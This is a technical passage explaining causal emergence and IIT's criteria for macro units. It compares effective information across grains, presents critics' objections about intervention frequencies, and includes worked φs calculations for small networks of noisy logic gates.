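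Suppose we treat states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state. To set the system to this group, the experimenter picks one of the three at random. The group always leads to itself, as does state 4. Determinism is now 1, degeneracy is still 0, and effective information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi call such a gain *causal emergence*, and here it is 0.19 bits. The transitions among the three states are as noisy as before, but the coarse description doesn't distinguish between those states.

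A coarser description can also have more effective information because it removes convergence. In one of the 2013 examples, six noiseless AND gates form three pairs in a ring, and both gates in a pair read both gates of the previous pair. A pair goes to 11 if the previous pair was in 11, and to 00 if it was in any of the other three states. Because of this convergence, degeneracy is 0.59 and effective information is only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. If each pair counts as one unit, which is on when both gates are on, each unit copies the one before it and effective information is 3 bits.

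Grouping can work across time as well as space. The 2013 paper includes two units that respond only to two spikes in a row and then send two spikes themselves. The paper's examples are these:

| System | Fine description (bits) | Best coarse description (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates, grouped in pairs | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Six noiseless AND gates, grouped in pairs | 2.43 | 3 |
| Two bursting units, with two updates grouped into one | 1.38 | 2 |
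| Nine neuron-like units, grouped in threes over two updates | 0.59 | 3.51 |

In many systems, grouping doesn't increase causal power. The copying pair already has the maximum, so no grouping can improve on it. Noise alone doesn't guarantee a gain either. Hoel points out that grouping never helps when all the rows of the TPM contain the same probabilities in different orders and the columns do too. The pair that copies with reliabilities of 90% and 80% is a system of this kind.

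### Two different experiments

In the four-state example, the whole gain comes from how often the experimenter sets the system to state 4, which is a quarter of the time at the fine grain and half of the time at the coarse grain. Since states 1, 2 and 3 have identical effects, the next state shows only whether the system started in state 4. Effective information is the entropy of that yes-or-no answer, which is 0.81 bits if the answer is yes a quarter of the time and 1 bit if it is yes half of the time. An experimenter who kept all four states separate would also get 1 bit by choosing state 4 half of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. The six AND gates form three pairs, and the same calculation applies to each pair, which gives 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 bits at the fine grain and 3 bits at the coarse grain.

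The gap can be much wider. If 999 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, effective information is 0.011 bits at the fine grain and still 1 bit at the coarse grain. The state that stays put is as reliable as before, but at the fine grain the experimenter chooses it only once in a thousand trials. If the experimenter sets the fine states with the same frequencies in both cases, merging states can never increase the mutual information, because the merged states contain no information that the separate ones lack.

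With the same intervention frequencies at both grains, the fine description would sometimes even have more effective information than the coarse one. Hoel describes a system of eight states in which one state always leads to itself and the other seven move among themselves, each with somewhat different probabilities. Effective information is 0.81 bits at the fine grain and 1 bit when the seven are grouped. If the experimenter set the fine states with the frequencies used in the coarse analysis, effective information at the fine grain would be more than 1 bit, because the next state would also give some information about which of the seven came before.

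Critics of causal emergence include Joe Dewhurst (2021) and Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, whose 2022 paper is subtitled *When distortions in a map obscure the territory*. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) summarise two criticisms, that the measure is unsound because it requires equally frequent interventions, and that it captures a kind of explanation rather than causation itself.

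Hoel's first reply uses Claude Shannon's idea of *capacity*, the most information a noisy channel can carry, given the best choice of how often to send each symbol. Hoel treats a system as a channel from interventions to effects, and a coarse description as a code for using it. In the four-state example, sending a different message with each state attempts 2 bits per step but produces many errors. Using only "group" and "state 4" sends 1 bit per step with no errors.

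The analogy is accurate, but it also supports the critics. Capacity is a property of the fine-grained table, and Hoel accepts that no coarse description can exceed it. So grouping states is a way to find good interventions on a system whose full causal structure is already in the fine-grained description.

Hoel (2026) also replies in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that each description should have its own set of interventions, all performed equally often. Otherwise, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". This is a good reason to test a switch by flipping it up as often as down. But it only justifies a convention for measuring each level separately. Claiming that one level has *more* causal power also requires a reason to compare the two results.

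Hoel also suggested in 2016 that nature may sometimes drive a system with the frequencies that suit a coarse description. In that case, the best grain would depend partly on the system's surroundings, whereas under IIT the grain is supposed to follow from the system itself.

### Other measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel tested whether causal emergence occurs only with effective information. They applied a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields to a model with sixteen states in two groups of eight. The system always moves from a state in one group to a state in the other. The coarse description therefore has two states that alternate with certainty, however much noise or convergence there is among the sixteen states. For each measure, they subtracted the value at the fine grain from the value at the coarse grain.

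They chose the interventions in three ways: setting all states equally often, setting each state as often as it occurs when the system runs by itself, and setting only states similar to the present one. Every measure showed causal emergence in some cases, mostly when the fine grain had a lot of noise and convergence. The fine grain usually had the higher value when it was deterministic.

The exception was effective information calculated with the system's own frequencies, which on average showed no gain. Calculated this way, effective information is ordinary mutual information, which can't increase when states merge. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information with these frequencies is a poor measure of causation. For example, if each unit in a ring copies the one before it and all the units are off, they stay off. The mutual information is then 0 bits, although each unit controls the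 next.

The other measures avoid the objection about different experiments, as the four-state system shows. The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed one of them, which is the probability of the effect given the cause minus its probability given the alternatives to that cause. Suppose the experimenter chooses state 4 half of the time and the other three a sixth of the time each, so that the frequencies match at both grains. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3. Without state 1, the probability of state 2 is 2/15, so the measure is 0.2. At the coarse grain, the group of the other three states always leads to itself and state 4 never leads to the group, so the measure is 1.

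The coarse and fine descriptions specify different effects. "The next state is 2" is more specific than "the next state is 1, 2 or 3", so it can't be more likely. A measure that starts from the probability of a single outcome therefore tends to favour coarse outcomes. Agreement among the dozen measures is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Comolatti and Hoel trace nearly all of them to the same two ingredients, and several are identical. The ingredients are *sufficiency*, the probability of the effect given the cause, and *necessity*, which is 1 minus the probability of the effect without the cause. The test shows that the result holds for a family of measures, but it can't show that these measure an amount of causation that can be compared across grains.

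### A revised theory

Hoel responded to the criticism of uniform interventions with a revised theory, first in the preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) and then in the 2026 article. The revised theory drops the factor log₂ n and scores each description by its effectiveness alone, or by the sum of its average sufficiency and necessity, minus 1. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

The revised theory also measures causal emergence along a path of successive groupings, from the finest description to a coarser one, instead of at a single best level. Each step contributes the increase in effectiveness it brings. Groupings count only if their behaviour matches that of the underlying states. In the four-state example, effectiveness is 0.41 for the finest description, 0.58 when states 1 and 2 form a group, and 1 when state 3 joins them. The steps contribute 0.17 and 0.42, so the total causal emergence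 is 0.59.

Hoel then measures how evenly the gains are spread over the path by calculating their entropy, and calls the result *emergent complexity*. Here the two steps contribute 29% and 71% of the gain, which gives an entropy of 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two steps. A system whose gains all come from a single step has an emergent complexity of 0.

In one of Hoel's examples, eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. The original theory finds no causal emergence, since effective information is 1 bit at both grains. Effectiveness, however, rises from 1/3 for the eight states to 1 for the two groups, and Hoel presents this as a case that the original theory missed. The groups are the same size, so setting the eight states equally often also sets the two groups equally often. The rise therefore can't be a result of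 using different interventions.

However, both descriptions carry the same 1 bit. Effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1 because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. Scientists have good reason to prefer the coarse description because it is more reliable and more compact. It has more causal power if causal power is a proportion, but not if it is a quantity, and the calculation doesn't determine which it is.

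For the choice of units, the more important change is that coarse levels no longer replace fine ones. In the revised theory, each level adds its own contribution, and the finest level keeps what it has. Hoel finds it counterintuitive that, in the original theory, a coarse level could exclude the fine one even when it grouped states that behave differently. Anyone who needs a single level can still choose the description with the highest score, or the finest of these if several tie. Unlike IIT, though, the revised theory doesn't require every system to have exactly one grain.

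### Coarse-graining and integrated information

Effective information cannot show whether a group of units forms a single system. In 2016, Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi therefore examined Φ, as defined in IIT 3.0, and concluded that it too can be highest at a coarse grain, in space, in time or in both, if the fine grain is noisy or convergent. An early version of their paper is the second chapter of Hoel's thesis.

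They used *coarse-graining*, in which the state of a macro unit depends only on how many of its constituents are on, not on which ones. For a pair, 00, 01 and 10 can count as "off" and 11 as "on". A grouping that counts 00 and 10 as "off" and 01 and 11 as "on" isn't allowed, because it requires telling 10 from 01. Six of the 14 ways to turn a pair of on-or-off units into a single on-or-off unit are coarse-grainings. The "match" unit from the earlier example is one of the six, since a pair matches when zero or two of its units are on.

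PyPhi's *Emergence (coarse-graining and blackboxing)*, a documentation page for the software that Tononi's group uses to calculate Φ, works through a network of four gates in two pairs. If both gates in one pair are on, both gates in the other will certainly be on next. Otherwise, each gate in the other pair turns on with probability 0.3. This rule gives the 1.15 and 1.55 bits of effective information in the first row of the table above. With all four gates off, Φ is 0.114, but it rises to 0.597 if each pair is treated as one unit that is on only when both its gates are on.

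PyPhi found this description by searching every grouping of the gates and every allowed definition of the macro states. It rejects some candidates before the calculation starts. Setting a macro unit to "off" means choosing at random among several fine states, and if that choice affects two macro units at once, their next states will be correlated, which the theory doesn't allow. One rejected candidate groups three gates into a unit that is on only when all three are on, and leaves the fourth gate as it is.

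The critics' point about interventions applies here too. The calculation sets a macro pair to "on" half the time, but both gates are on in only a quarter of the fine states. Hoel notes that IIT can justify equal frequencies by appealing to the system's own perspective, but only to people who accept the theory's postulates.

### Black-boxing

Coarse-graining suits constituents that are similar. A neuron consists of many kinds of molecules with different jobs, and counting how many are active would obscure those differences. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) therefore uses another definition. In *black-boxing*, the state of a macro unit is the state of one chosen constituent, called the output, at the last fine update of each longer step. In a simplified neuron made of synapses, a cell body and the start of the axon, the output would be the start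 of the axon.

For a pair of on-or-off units, A and B, black-boxing allows four of the 14 possible definitions of the macro unit. In these, the macro unit always takes either the same state as one chosen constituent or the opposite state. Four other definitions, such as "on only when A is on and B is off", fit neither black-boxing nor coarse-graining. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi regard the two methods as the ends of a range, from boxes with a single output to groups in which every constituent is an output.

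A black box must have at least one input, one output and two states. All its constituents must contribute to the output, and no constituent can belong to two boxes. To find out what the boxes do, one sets their outputs, starts the hidden constituents in random states, lets everything inside the boxes run undisturbed, and reads the outputs at the end of the longer time step. Any connection that leaves a box from somewhere other than its output carries only noise.

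Their simplest example has three XOR gates, each of which reads the other two. Every signal between gates passes through a relay that copies it one update later. The fine description has nine units (three gates and six relays), all off. The coarse description groups each gate with its two incoming relays to make three boxes, and treats two updates as one step. Φ is 0.25 for the nine units and 1.875 for the three boxes.

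The relays weaken the fine description. A relay on its own has no predictable effect, because the XOR gate it feeds also depends on the gate's other input. Two relays that feed the same gate together determine what it will do, but their causes are separate because each relay copied a different gate. Only the three XOR gates, each taken individually, have irreducible causes and effects, and the least damaging cut affects just one of them.

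In the coarse description, pairs of boxes have irreducible causes and effects. If two boxes are off, then all three boxes must previously have been in the same state, and the third box will be off next. No single box specifies this much. Because each pair has a cause involving all three boxes, any cut damages every pair.

The objection about interventions doesn't apply to this example. The state of a box is the state of one unit, which is on in exactly half of the fine states, so setting the boxes' states equally often is the same as setting the nine units' states equally often. The gain comes from the longer step and the hidden relays. However, the gain depends on the version of integrated information, because both descriptions are deterministic and φs would be 0 for each under the 2026 formula.

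Φ doesn't rise steadily as a description becomes coarser. A second example has 55 NOR gates, which turn on only when all their inputs are off, in five groups of eleven. With every gate on, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi found these values:

| Description | Number of units | Updates per step | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOR gates | 55 | 1 | 0.453 |
| Boxes that act as AND or OR gates | 20 | 2 | 0.080 |
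| Boxes that turn on when most of their inputs are on | 5 | 4 | 2.333 |

All the other black-box descriptions they tested had a Φ of 0. The three in the table are *local maxima*, which means that Φ falls if you add or remove a single fine unit, move one to a different box, or change the length of the step by one update. An investigator who started with the NOR gates and stopped as soon as Φ fell would therefore miss the coarsest description, which has the highest Φ. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi suggest that all three are natural levels for a scientist to study, but according to IIT only the one with the highest Φ could be a substrate of consciousness.

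### Cuts through the inside of a unit

The two separate copying pairs, AB and CD, had a Φ of 4 bits when A was grouped with C and B with D. To prevent this, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi used the boxes as units to calculate causes and effects, but looked for the weakest cut among the connections between the fine units, including those inside a box. This again allows a cut between AB and CD, even though it runs through both boxes. The cut loses nothing, so Φ is 0. With this method, any disconnected system has a Φ of 0, however its units are grouped.

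They argued that a box made of unrelated parts isn't one physical thing, so it can't be a unit. The test rules out such boxes, but it treats hidden constituents inconsistently. The calculation of what the boxes do to one another counts hidden constituents only through their box's output, while the search for the weakest cut counts them as separate parts of the system.

The resulting number also combines two questions, whether each box is a single thing and whether the boxes together form a single system, so a low Φ could reflect a weak connection either inside one box or between boxes. The test rules out a box made of completely independent parts, but it doesn't require a box to be more integrated than other units built from the same constituents. *Intrinsic units* abandons this test and instead sets a separate condition that each macro unit must meet before one considers whether the units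 form a system.

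## The 2026 criterion for intrinsic units

William Marshall, Graham Findlay, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published their criterion in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in April 2026. They call the units that make up a complex *intrinsic units*, whatever their grain. Neuroscientists can have good reasons to study ion channels, neurons and whole brain regions, but according to IIT, only one way of dividing the brain into units is intrinsic to the brain, and only that one accounts for experience.

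To find it, one first works out which groups of components could each count as a single unit, then compares all the systems that such units could form and picks the system with the highest φs.

### How to define a macro unit

Micro units are the finest units that anyone can set and observe. A *macro unit* combines several micro units, several updates, or both. To define one, Marshall and colleagues specify four things:

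- its *constituents*, the micro units that belong to it
- its update length, counted in micro updates
- a *mapping*, which assigns "on" or "off" to every sequence of states that the constituents could go through in that time
- its share of the background units

Suppose the constituents are A and B and the update length is two. A sequence then has four values, the states of A and B one step ago and now, so there are 16 possible sequences. The macro unit could be defined as on whenever A is on now, whenever at least three of the four values are on, or only when A was on one step ago and B is on now. The group's earlier papers used coarse-graining or black-boxing, but the 2026 definition allows any mapping that gives "on" for some sequences and "off" for others. The macro state always depends on the two most recent micro updates, so it can change at every micro update.

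The share of the background matters only when an update lasts longer than one step. Suppose A has no direct connection to B but connects to an outside unit R, which connects to B. A can't affect B in one step, but in two steps it can affect B through R. Marshall and colleagues count this influence if R belongs to A's share of the background. If another unit of the system, C, also sends signals to R, the calculation replaces C's signals with noise. The researchers divide the background in whichever way gives the complex the highest φs.

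The constituents of a macro unit can themselves be macro units at a finer grain, which Marshall and colleagues call *meso units*. In their example, a macro unit has four micro units, grouped into two meso units of two. A meso update lasts four micro updates and a macro update lasts two meso updates, so the macro unit's state depends on eight micro updates. Grouping micro units into meso units restricts how their states can be mapped to the macro unit's state. Over a single update, there are 65,534 ways to map four micro units onto one on-or-off unit. If two pairs serve as meso units, there are 14 mappings for each pair and 14 for combining them, so at most 2,744 in total.

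Marshall and colleagues conjecture that large complexes usually need such levels, because a large set of fine units tends to have a weak point somewhere and its probabilities are spread over a huge number of states. A few coarser units can more easily be reliable and strongly connected. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

The units of a system can have different grains. One unit could be a single component with an update of one step, and another could be a group of four components with an update of eight steps. In the 2018 work on black-boxing, by contrast, all the boxes shared one time step. IIT's postulates require each unit to have a definite grain, but that grain can differ between units.

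### The parts must act on one another

The constituents of a macro unit, treated as a system, must have a φs above zero. Albantakis and colleagues outlined this condition in 2023, arguing that otherwise one could "make something out of nothing". The condition rules out the grouping of A with C and B with D that gave two separate copying pairs a Φ of 4 bits, because A and C don't affect each other.

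A φs above zero requires influence in both directions, so the condition also excludes some of the group's earlier examples. In the simplest black-boxing example, the two relays in each box affect its XOR gate, but the gate doesn't affect them, so the box has a φs of 0. The simplified neuron in the 2018 paper fails for the same reason, because its signals travel only from the synapses to the cell body and then to the start of the axon. In real neurons, electrical signals also spread back from the axon towards the synapses, so a more detailed model might meet the condition.

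The revised φs in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* makes the condition even stricter. A group of perfectly reliable components now has a φs of 0, so it can never be a macro unit, however densely its parts are connected.

IIT states its postulates for the substrate of consciousness as a whole, so applying them to each unit is an extra step. Albantakis and colleagues justify this step by saying that a complex's causal power depends on its units. However, a micro unit with no connection to itself still counts as a unit, even though its φs is 0 on its own. This exemption makes sense because a micro unit has no parts that could fail to form a unified whole. The condition therefore requires composite units to be unified, but it does not require every unit to exist for itself.

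### Nothing inside may be more integrated

Besides having a φs above zero, the constituents of a macro unit must be *maximally irreducible within*, which means that together they have a higher φs than any admissible system that is made from some of them and whose updates are no longer than the macro unit's. Marshall and colleagues show why this second condition is needed with four micro units at the corners of a square, A above B and C above D, all off. Each unit has a 5% chance of being on at the next update. That chance rises by 5 percentage points if the unit itself is on and by 60 points if its horizontal neighbour is on.

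They then vary the influence between vertical neighbours and ask whether a vertical pair, such as A and B, could be a macro unit:

| Rise in a unit's chance of being on when its vertical neighbour is on | φs of a vertical pair (ibits) | φs of a single unit (ibits) | Can the pair be a macro unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.024 | No |
| 1 point | 0.005 | 0.024 | No |
| 25 points | 0.17 | 0.023 | Yes |

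These values use the 2023 formula, as do all the calculations in the *Intrinsic units* paper. Without vertical links, cutting A from B changes nothing, so the pair fails the first condition. With links of 1 point, the cut changes each unit's chance of staying off by only half a point. The pair is then integrated, but each unit alone has a higher φs than the pair because of its influence on itself. With links of 25 points, the pair has a much higher φs than either unit alone. The pair overtakes the single units when the vertical links are a little under 5 points, about as strong as each unit's link to itself.

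Near that changeover, small differences determine whether the pair qualifies. If both vertical links are 5 points, the three possible cuts tie, IIT's rule for ties selects the largest value, and the pair qualifies with a φs of 0.026 ibits. If one link is 4.9 points instead, there is no tie, φs halves to about 0.013 ibits, and the pair fails.

A more serious problem is that the standard is relative to the scores of a pair's own units. The weakly linked pair fails because each of its units scores 0.024 alone, entirely from the unit's influence on itself. Without that influence, a single unit has a φs of 0 and the pair with 1-point links still has about 0.005, so the pair qualifies. If each vertical pair counts as on when at least one of its units is on, the system of two pairs has a φs of 0.76 ibits, compared with 0.59 for the best set of micro units. The revised formula gives 0.30 and 0.15,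 respectively. Two nearly independent units can therefore still form a macro unit, which the condition was supposed to prevent.

In one of Marshall and colleagues' own examples, a pair of units also scores only 0.005, but it qualifies because each unit scores 0 alone.

Their result for the square also depends on a software setting. CSC-UW's code repository *Marshall-Intrinsic-Units* lists a PyPhi option, off by default, that lets single micro units connected to themselves have integrated information. With the option off, a single unit would score 0 and the pair with 1-point links would pass. They turned the option on, which agrees with IIT 4.0.

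### Why a unit only has to beat its own parts

A complex must have a higher φs than every system that overlaps it, but a macro unit only needs a higher φs than the systems inside it. When the vertical links are 25 points, the horizontal pair A and C has a φs of 0.67, about four times that of the vertical pair A and B. This doesn't disqualify the vertical pair as a macro unit, because C lies outside it.

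Marshall and colleagues don't require a macro unit to be more integrated than every system that overlaps it, because the theory is meant to maximise the integration of the complex, not of each unit. Such a requirement would also prevent any complex from including a macro unit alongside other units. The macro unit would have to be more integrated than any larger system it belonged to, so it would be a complex itself, and because complexes can't overlap, the larger system couldn't be one.

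It is less clear why a unit must be more integrated than its own parts. Marshall and colleagues derive this condition from exclusion, the requirement that a unit have a definite border for a definite reason. But they also say that a unit's border should be the one that gives the complex the highest φs, which already supplies a definite border and a reason for it. The condition therefore rests mainly on the intuition that nearly independent things don't make one thing. Many people will share that intuition, but it goes beyond exclusion, and the example without self-influence shows that the condition only partly captures it.

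### No micro unit may serve two macro units

Marshall and colleagues want to count each micro unit's causal power only once. Within one system, a micro unit therefore can't be a constituent of two macro units or belong to two units' shares of the background. It also can't be a constituent of one unit and carry influence for another.

Tononi and others had applied the same idea to grains in *Only what exists can cause* (2022). Suppose the intrinsic units of the brain's main complex are minicolumns, groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons. Then neither the neurons in them nor larger columns or whole regions can also be intrinsic units. Otherwise, causal power would be "multiplied for free".

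The ban on shared constituents is hard to object to. If two units had a constituent in common, setting one would partly set the other, and no cut could cleanly separate them. The ban on shared relays is more of a choice. It applies only to units within a single complex. Two complexes may use the same background unit, and one complex may serve as background for another. Marshall and colleagues explain the difference by saying that units contribute causal power to the complex and background units don't. But a relay in A's share of the background helps determine what A does to B. One could instead let a relay serve several units and remove only the correlations this creates between them. Under the current rule, if many units communicate through one outside hub, the hub can carry the influence of only one of them.

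### Finding the complex

A system is *admissible* if every unit in it meets these conditions. A complex is an admissible system with a higher φs than every other admissible system that shares a micro constituent with it. Descriptions of the same tissue as neurons and as minicolumns therefore compete, as do two mappings of the same group of neurons. Systems that share only background units don't compete.

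Taken literally, this definition has a small gap. Swapping "on" and "off" in a macro unit's mapping gives a system with the same φs, so the two versions tie. The definition works if the two versions count as one system, which fits the paper's view that "on" and "off" are simply each other's opposites.

Testing whether a group is maximally irreducible within requires the φs of every admissible system inside it, and some of those systems may contain macro units that have to pass the same test. Marshall and colleagues therefore work upwards from the micro units, all of which count as possible units. With four micro units there are 15 sets to test. Suppose that the pairs AB and CD pass. Each can become a macro unit under any of its 14 mappings, α from AB and β from CD. The next round includes new systems, such as α with β, and α with C and D, which mixes grains. To test whether all four micro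 units could form one larger unit, the search compares A, B, C and D with α and β and with the mixtures, and takes whichever has the highest φs as the constituents. The search continues until no new units appear.

Marshall and colleagues argue that the search must end because macro units can't overlap. That limits the number of ways to group a finite number of micro units, but not the length of an update. They also argue that a longer update never increases a single unit's intrinsic information, because noise accumulates from step to step and reduces it. This is true of the 2023 formula.

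This isn't true of the revised formula, which penalises units that are too predictable. A unit that keeps its state 90% of the time has a φs of 0.15 ibits over one update, 0.29 over two and 0.40 over three, after which the value falls. For a unit that keeps its state 99.9% of the time, φs is highest with an update of about 360 steps. The best update length therefore grows with the unit's reliability, with no upper limit. Any particular noisy unit still has a best length, but the ban on overlap doesn't guarantee that a search will have reached it.

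### Exactly two states

Every unit, micro or macro, must have exactly two states. A unit needs at least two states to have a cause and an effect. Marshall and colleagues object that a third state needs an internal mechanism that no cut can affect. A micro unit can't contain such a mechanism, because it would then have finer parts. A macro unit can, but the macro system would then be credited with causal power that belongs to a finer level.

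The worry about hidden causal power is justified, because treating several units as one can raise φs. Under the 2023 formula, the noisy copying pair, with reliabilities of 90% and 80%, scores 0.49 ibits as two units and 1.10 as one unit with four states, because no partition can then separate A from B. A single unit with 1,024 states that always keeps its state would have a φs of 10 ibits, even though it has no parts to separate. Without some constraint, the highest φs might always go to a unit with more states. The revised formula reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The noisy pair scores 0.47 ibits either way, but a single unit with 1,024 states could still reach 2 ibits, while a two-state unit can't exceed 0.427.

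But cuts between macro units also miss mechanisms inside a two-state macro unit. The pair with a φs of 0.005 has a φs of 0.788 when treated as one on-or-off unit, and most of that comes from interactions between its two constituents, which these cuts don't affect. The rule therefore limits the causal power that the cuts can miss inside one unit, to 1 ibit under the 2023 formula, but doesn't reduce it to zero. The argument about micro units has a similar weakness. Nobody infers from a unit's two states that it must contain a mechanism for telling on from off, so it isn't obvious why a third state would imply one.

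The theory's history also suggests that the rule is a choice. The 2018 paper on black-boxing by Marshall and colleagues allowed a box to have "two or more" states. The 2023 formulation by Albantakis and colleagues did not limit the number of states a macro unit could have, although its postulates already required a definite grain. Tononi and Albantakis had themselves worked with many-state units in *Computing Integrated Information (Φ) in Discrete Dynamical Systems with Multi-Valued Elements* (Gomez, Mayner and colleagues, 2020), which extended PyPhi to handle such units and analysed thousands of random networks whose elements had between two and eight states.

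Among networks with the same number of elements, those with more states per element had a higher Φ on average. This supports some limit, since an unrestricted search would tend to favour units with many states. More states don't always raise Φ, though. Gomez and colleagues modelled three neurons that sometimes fire twice in a 10-millisecond window. Distinguishing zero, one and two spikes gave a lower Φ than distinguishing only firing from not firing, because the extra state made little causal difference.

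The rule is a real restriction if, as Gomez and colleagues concluded, several two-state units can't in general replace a unit with more states. They tested such a replacement on a model of the tumour-suppressing protein p53 and Mdm2, a protein that regulates it. In the model p53 has three levels and the two other components are on or off, which makes 12 states. Replacing p53 with two on-or-off units gives 16 states, four of which correspond to nothing in the original model. Integrated information (Φ) depends on how the system would behave from every state, so the modeller has to choose what happens from those four, and there are 65,536 ways to do so. Two published methods of making this choice gave Φ values that differed from the original's. In tests on random networks, some with a Φ of 0 had a positive Φ after translation, and some with a positive Φ had a Φ of 0.

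The rule also keeps the formula for φs valid. The formula corrects for the size of a cut by counting connections, which works only because noising an on-or-off input can at most halve a probability. Noising an input with eight states could reduce a probability to an eighth of its value, so the correction would have to change.

Two is the smallest number of states that leaves a unit any alternative, so a limit of two is less arbitrary than a limit of three or ten. But none of IIT's postulates specifies a number of states, and the theory could use a different safeguard, such as a cut that divides the inside of units with more than two states. Marshall and colleagues accept that many-state descriptions remain useful to an experimenter. For the complex itself, though, they conclude from the two-state limit that if a neuron's firing rate changes but its macro unit stays in the same state, the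 experience doesn't change at all.

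## Calculating integrated information for coarse units: worked examples

To calculate φs for a set of macro units that qualifies, one needs a table of how the units act on one another. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues build this table with a four-step procedure that first removes duplicate influences. They show that the same influence can be counted twice if one simply uses the micro TPM to work out the probability of every sequence of micro states and then translates the sequences into macro states.

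### From a micro table to a macro table

Because no micro unit may contribute to two macro units, the procedure has to exclude any influence that α exerts on γ through β's constituents. It also has to stop a background unit from passing on signals from both α and β.

The first step is to replace the responsible connections with noise, using a separate version of the micro TPM for each macro unit. The version for γ keeps all inputs to γ's own constituents and replaces all inputs to the other macro units' constituents with noise. A background unit in α's share keeps its inputs from α's constituents and from the rest of that share, and receives noise in place of all its other inputs. Background units in no macro unit's share receive only noise.

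Each macro unit needs its own version because a connection can be legitimate for one unit and a duplicate for another. For example, the connection from α to β must stay when one predicts what β will do next, but not when one predicts what γ will do. Unlike the 2018 black-boxing method of Marshall and colleagues, the new procedure keeps every direct connection into the unit being examined, whichever constituent sends the signal.

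In the copying pair, for example, A's value travels to B and back over two updates, which made A look like a memory cell. If A and B are both in the system, the version of the table for A replaces B's input with noise. B then holds a random value after one update, and A copies that value at the next, so A's old value never returns. B could carry A's value back only if B were outside the system, as part of A's share of the background.

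The second step extends the table from single updates to sequences. If a macro update lasts three micro updates, one multiplies the modified probabilities along each possible chain of three micro states. The noising has to come first, because a chained probability mixes direct and indirect routes inseparably.

The third step averages over the background units. To calculate effects, we start these units in their actual present state. To calculate causes, we infer their state just before the macro unit's current window began, applying Bayes' rule to the earliest micro state in that window and treating all previous states as equally likely.

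This step has to follow the second, because a background unit fixed at its present value couldn't relay any influence during the macro update. The averaging also has to come before the translation into macro states, because IIT treats background units at the micro grain, even if they are constituents of macro units in some other complex.

In the fourth step, one adds up the probabilities of all the micro sequences that count as "on" for a macro unit, which gives its chance of being on next from each micro state. One then finds this chance for each *macro* state by averaging. To set a macro unit to "off", for example, one sets its constituents equally often to every sequence that counts as off and averages the results. Finally, one multiplies the macro units' separate probabilities together, which removes correlations from shared inputs and restores the independence that IIT assumes.

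The φs calculation then treats the macro units exactly as it treats micro units. It sets each macro unit to on and off equally often, even if one state covers more micro states than the other. If every update lasts one micro step, the first two steps of the procedure change nothing, so the two simplest examples depend only on the fourth step.

### Two noisy AND gates

The smallest example in *Intrinsic units* has two micro units, A and B, both off, and nothing outside them. Each unit is a noisy AND gate that reads itself and its partner:

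| Now | Chance A is on next | Chance B is on next | Chance both are off next | Chance both are on next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Only A on | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.893 | 0.003 |
| Only B on | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.893 | 0.003 |
| Both on | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Each unit alone has a φs of 0, because while its partner is off, its own state makes no difference to what it does next.

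For the pair, the specified cause and the specified effect are both "both off". The fourth column adds up to 2.691, so the probability that both were off before, given that both are off now, is 0.9025 ÷ 2.691 = 0.335. Noising both connections lowers each unit's chance of staying off from 0.95 to 0.945, the average of 0.95 and 0.94, and lowers the chance that both stay off to 0.893. On the cause side this gives

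φc = 0.335 × log₂(0.9025 ÷ 0.893) = 0.005 ibits

The effect side gives 0.014, so φs is 0.005. The three possible cuts tie here, so this is the largest of their three values.

The pair scores so low because, in this state, changing one unit hardly affects the other. Switching on A alone raises B's chance of turning on by one percentage point. The strong effect occurs only when both units are on, and cutting a connection doesn't reveal it because the receiving unit is still off.

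Since the pair has a higher φs than either unit, it can form a macro unit, α. Marshall and colleagues tried all 14 mappings with an update of one step, and the highest φs came from counting α as on only when both A and B are on. "Off" then covers three micro states, which lead to "both on" with probabilities 0.0025, 0.003 and 0.003. The average is 0.0028, so α stays off with probability 0.9972. From on, it turns off with probability 0.0975:

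| α now | Off next | On next |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
| On | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

The average probability of being off next is 0.5473, and the probability that α was off before, given that it is off now, is 0.9972 ÷ (0.9972 + 0.0975) = 0.911. Nothing remains to cut, so by the 2023 formula

φs = 0.911 × log₂(0.9972 ÷ 0.5473) = 0.788 ibits

Part of this gain comes from removing the cut, which reduces the pair's intrinsic information from 0.142 to 0.005 ibits. The rest comes from the mapping, which merges three states with nearly the same effect. The pair's probable past is split almost evenly among those three states, the most likely having a probability of about 0.335, whereas α's probable past is a single state with a probability of 0.911.

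The result also depends on how often each intervention is made, as in Hoel's examples of causal emergence. Switching α on a quarter of the time instead of half would reduce the result to about 0.36 ibits. That is still about seventy times the value for the pair, so the choice of frequencies matters less here than it did for the four-state system.

### Coarse-graining two pairs

The next example has four micro units, all off, with A beside B in one row and C beside D in the other. Each unit has a 5% chance of being on at the next step. That chance rises by 1 percentage point if the unit is already on, by 10 points if its neighbour in the row is on, and by 80 points if *both* units in the other row are on.

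At the micro grain, the systems with the highest φs are the two rows, AB and CD, at 0.044 each. All four units together have a φs of 0.020, and a single unit has 0.004. The strong interaction between rows contributes little to these values because, as before, switching C on without D has no effect on A when everything is off.

Marshall and colleagues group each row into a macro unit that is on only when both its units are on. Applying the fourth step to α, made from A and B, and β, made from C and D, gives this table:

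| α now | β now | Chance that α is on next |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.007 |
| On | Off | 0.026 |
| Off | On | 0.786 |
| On | On | 0.922 |

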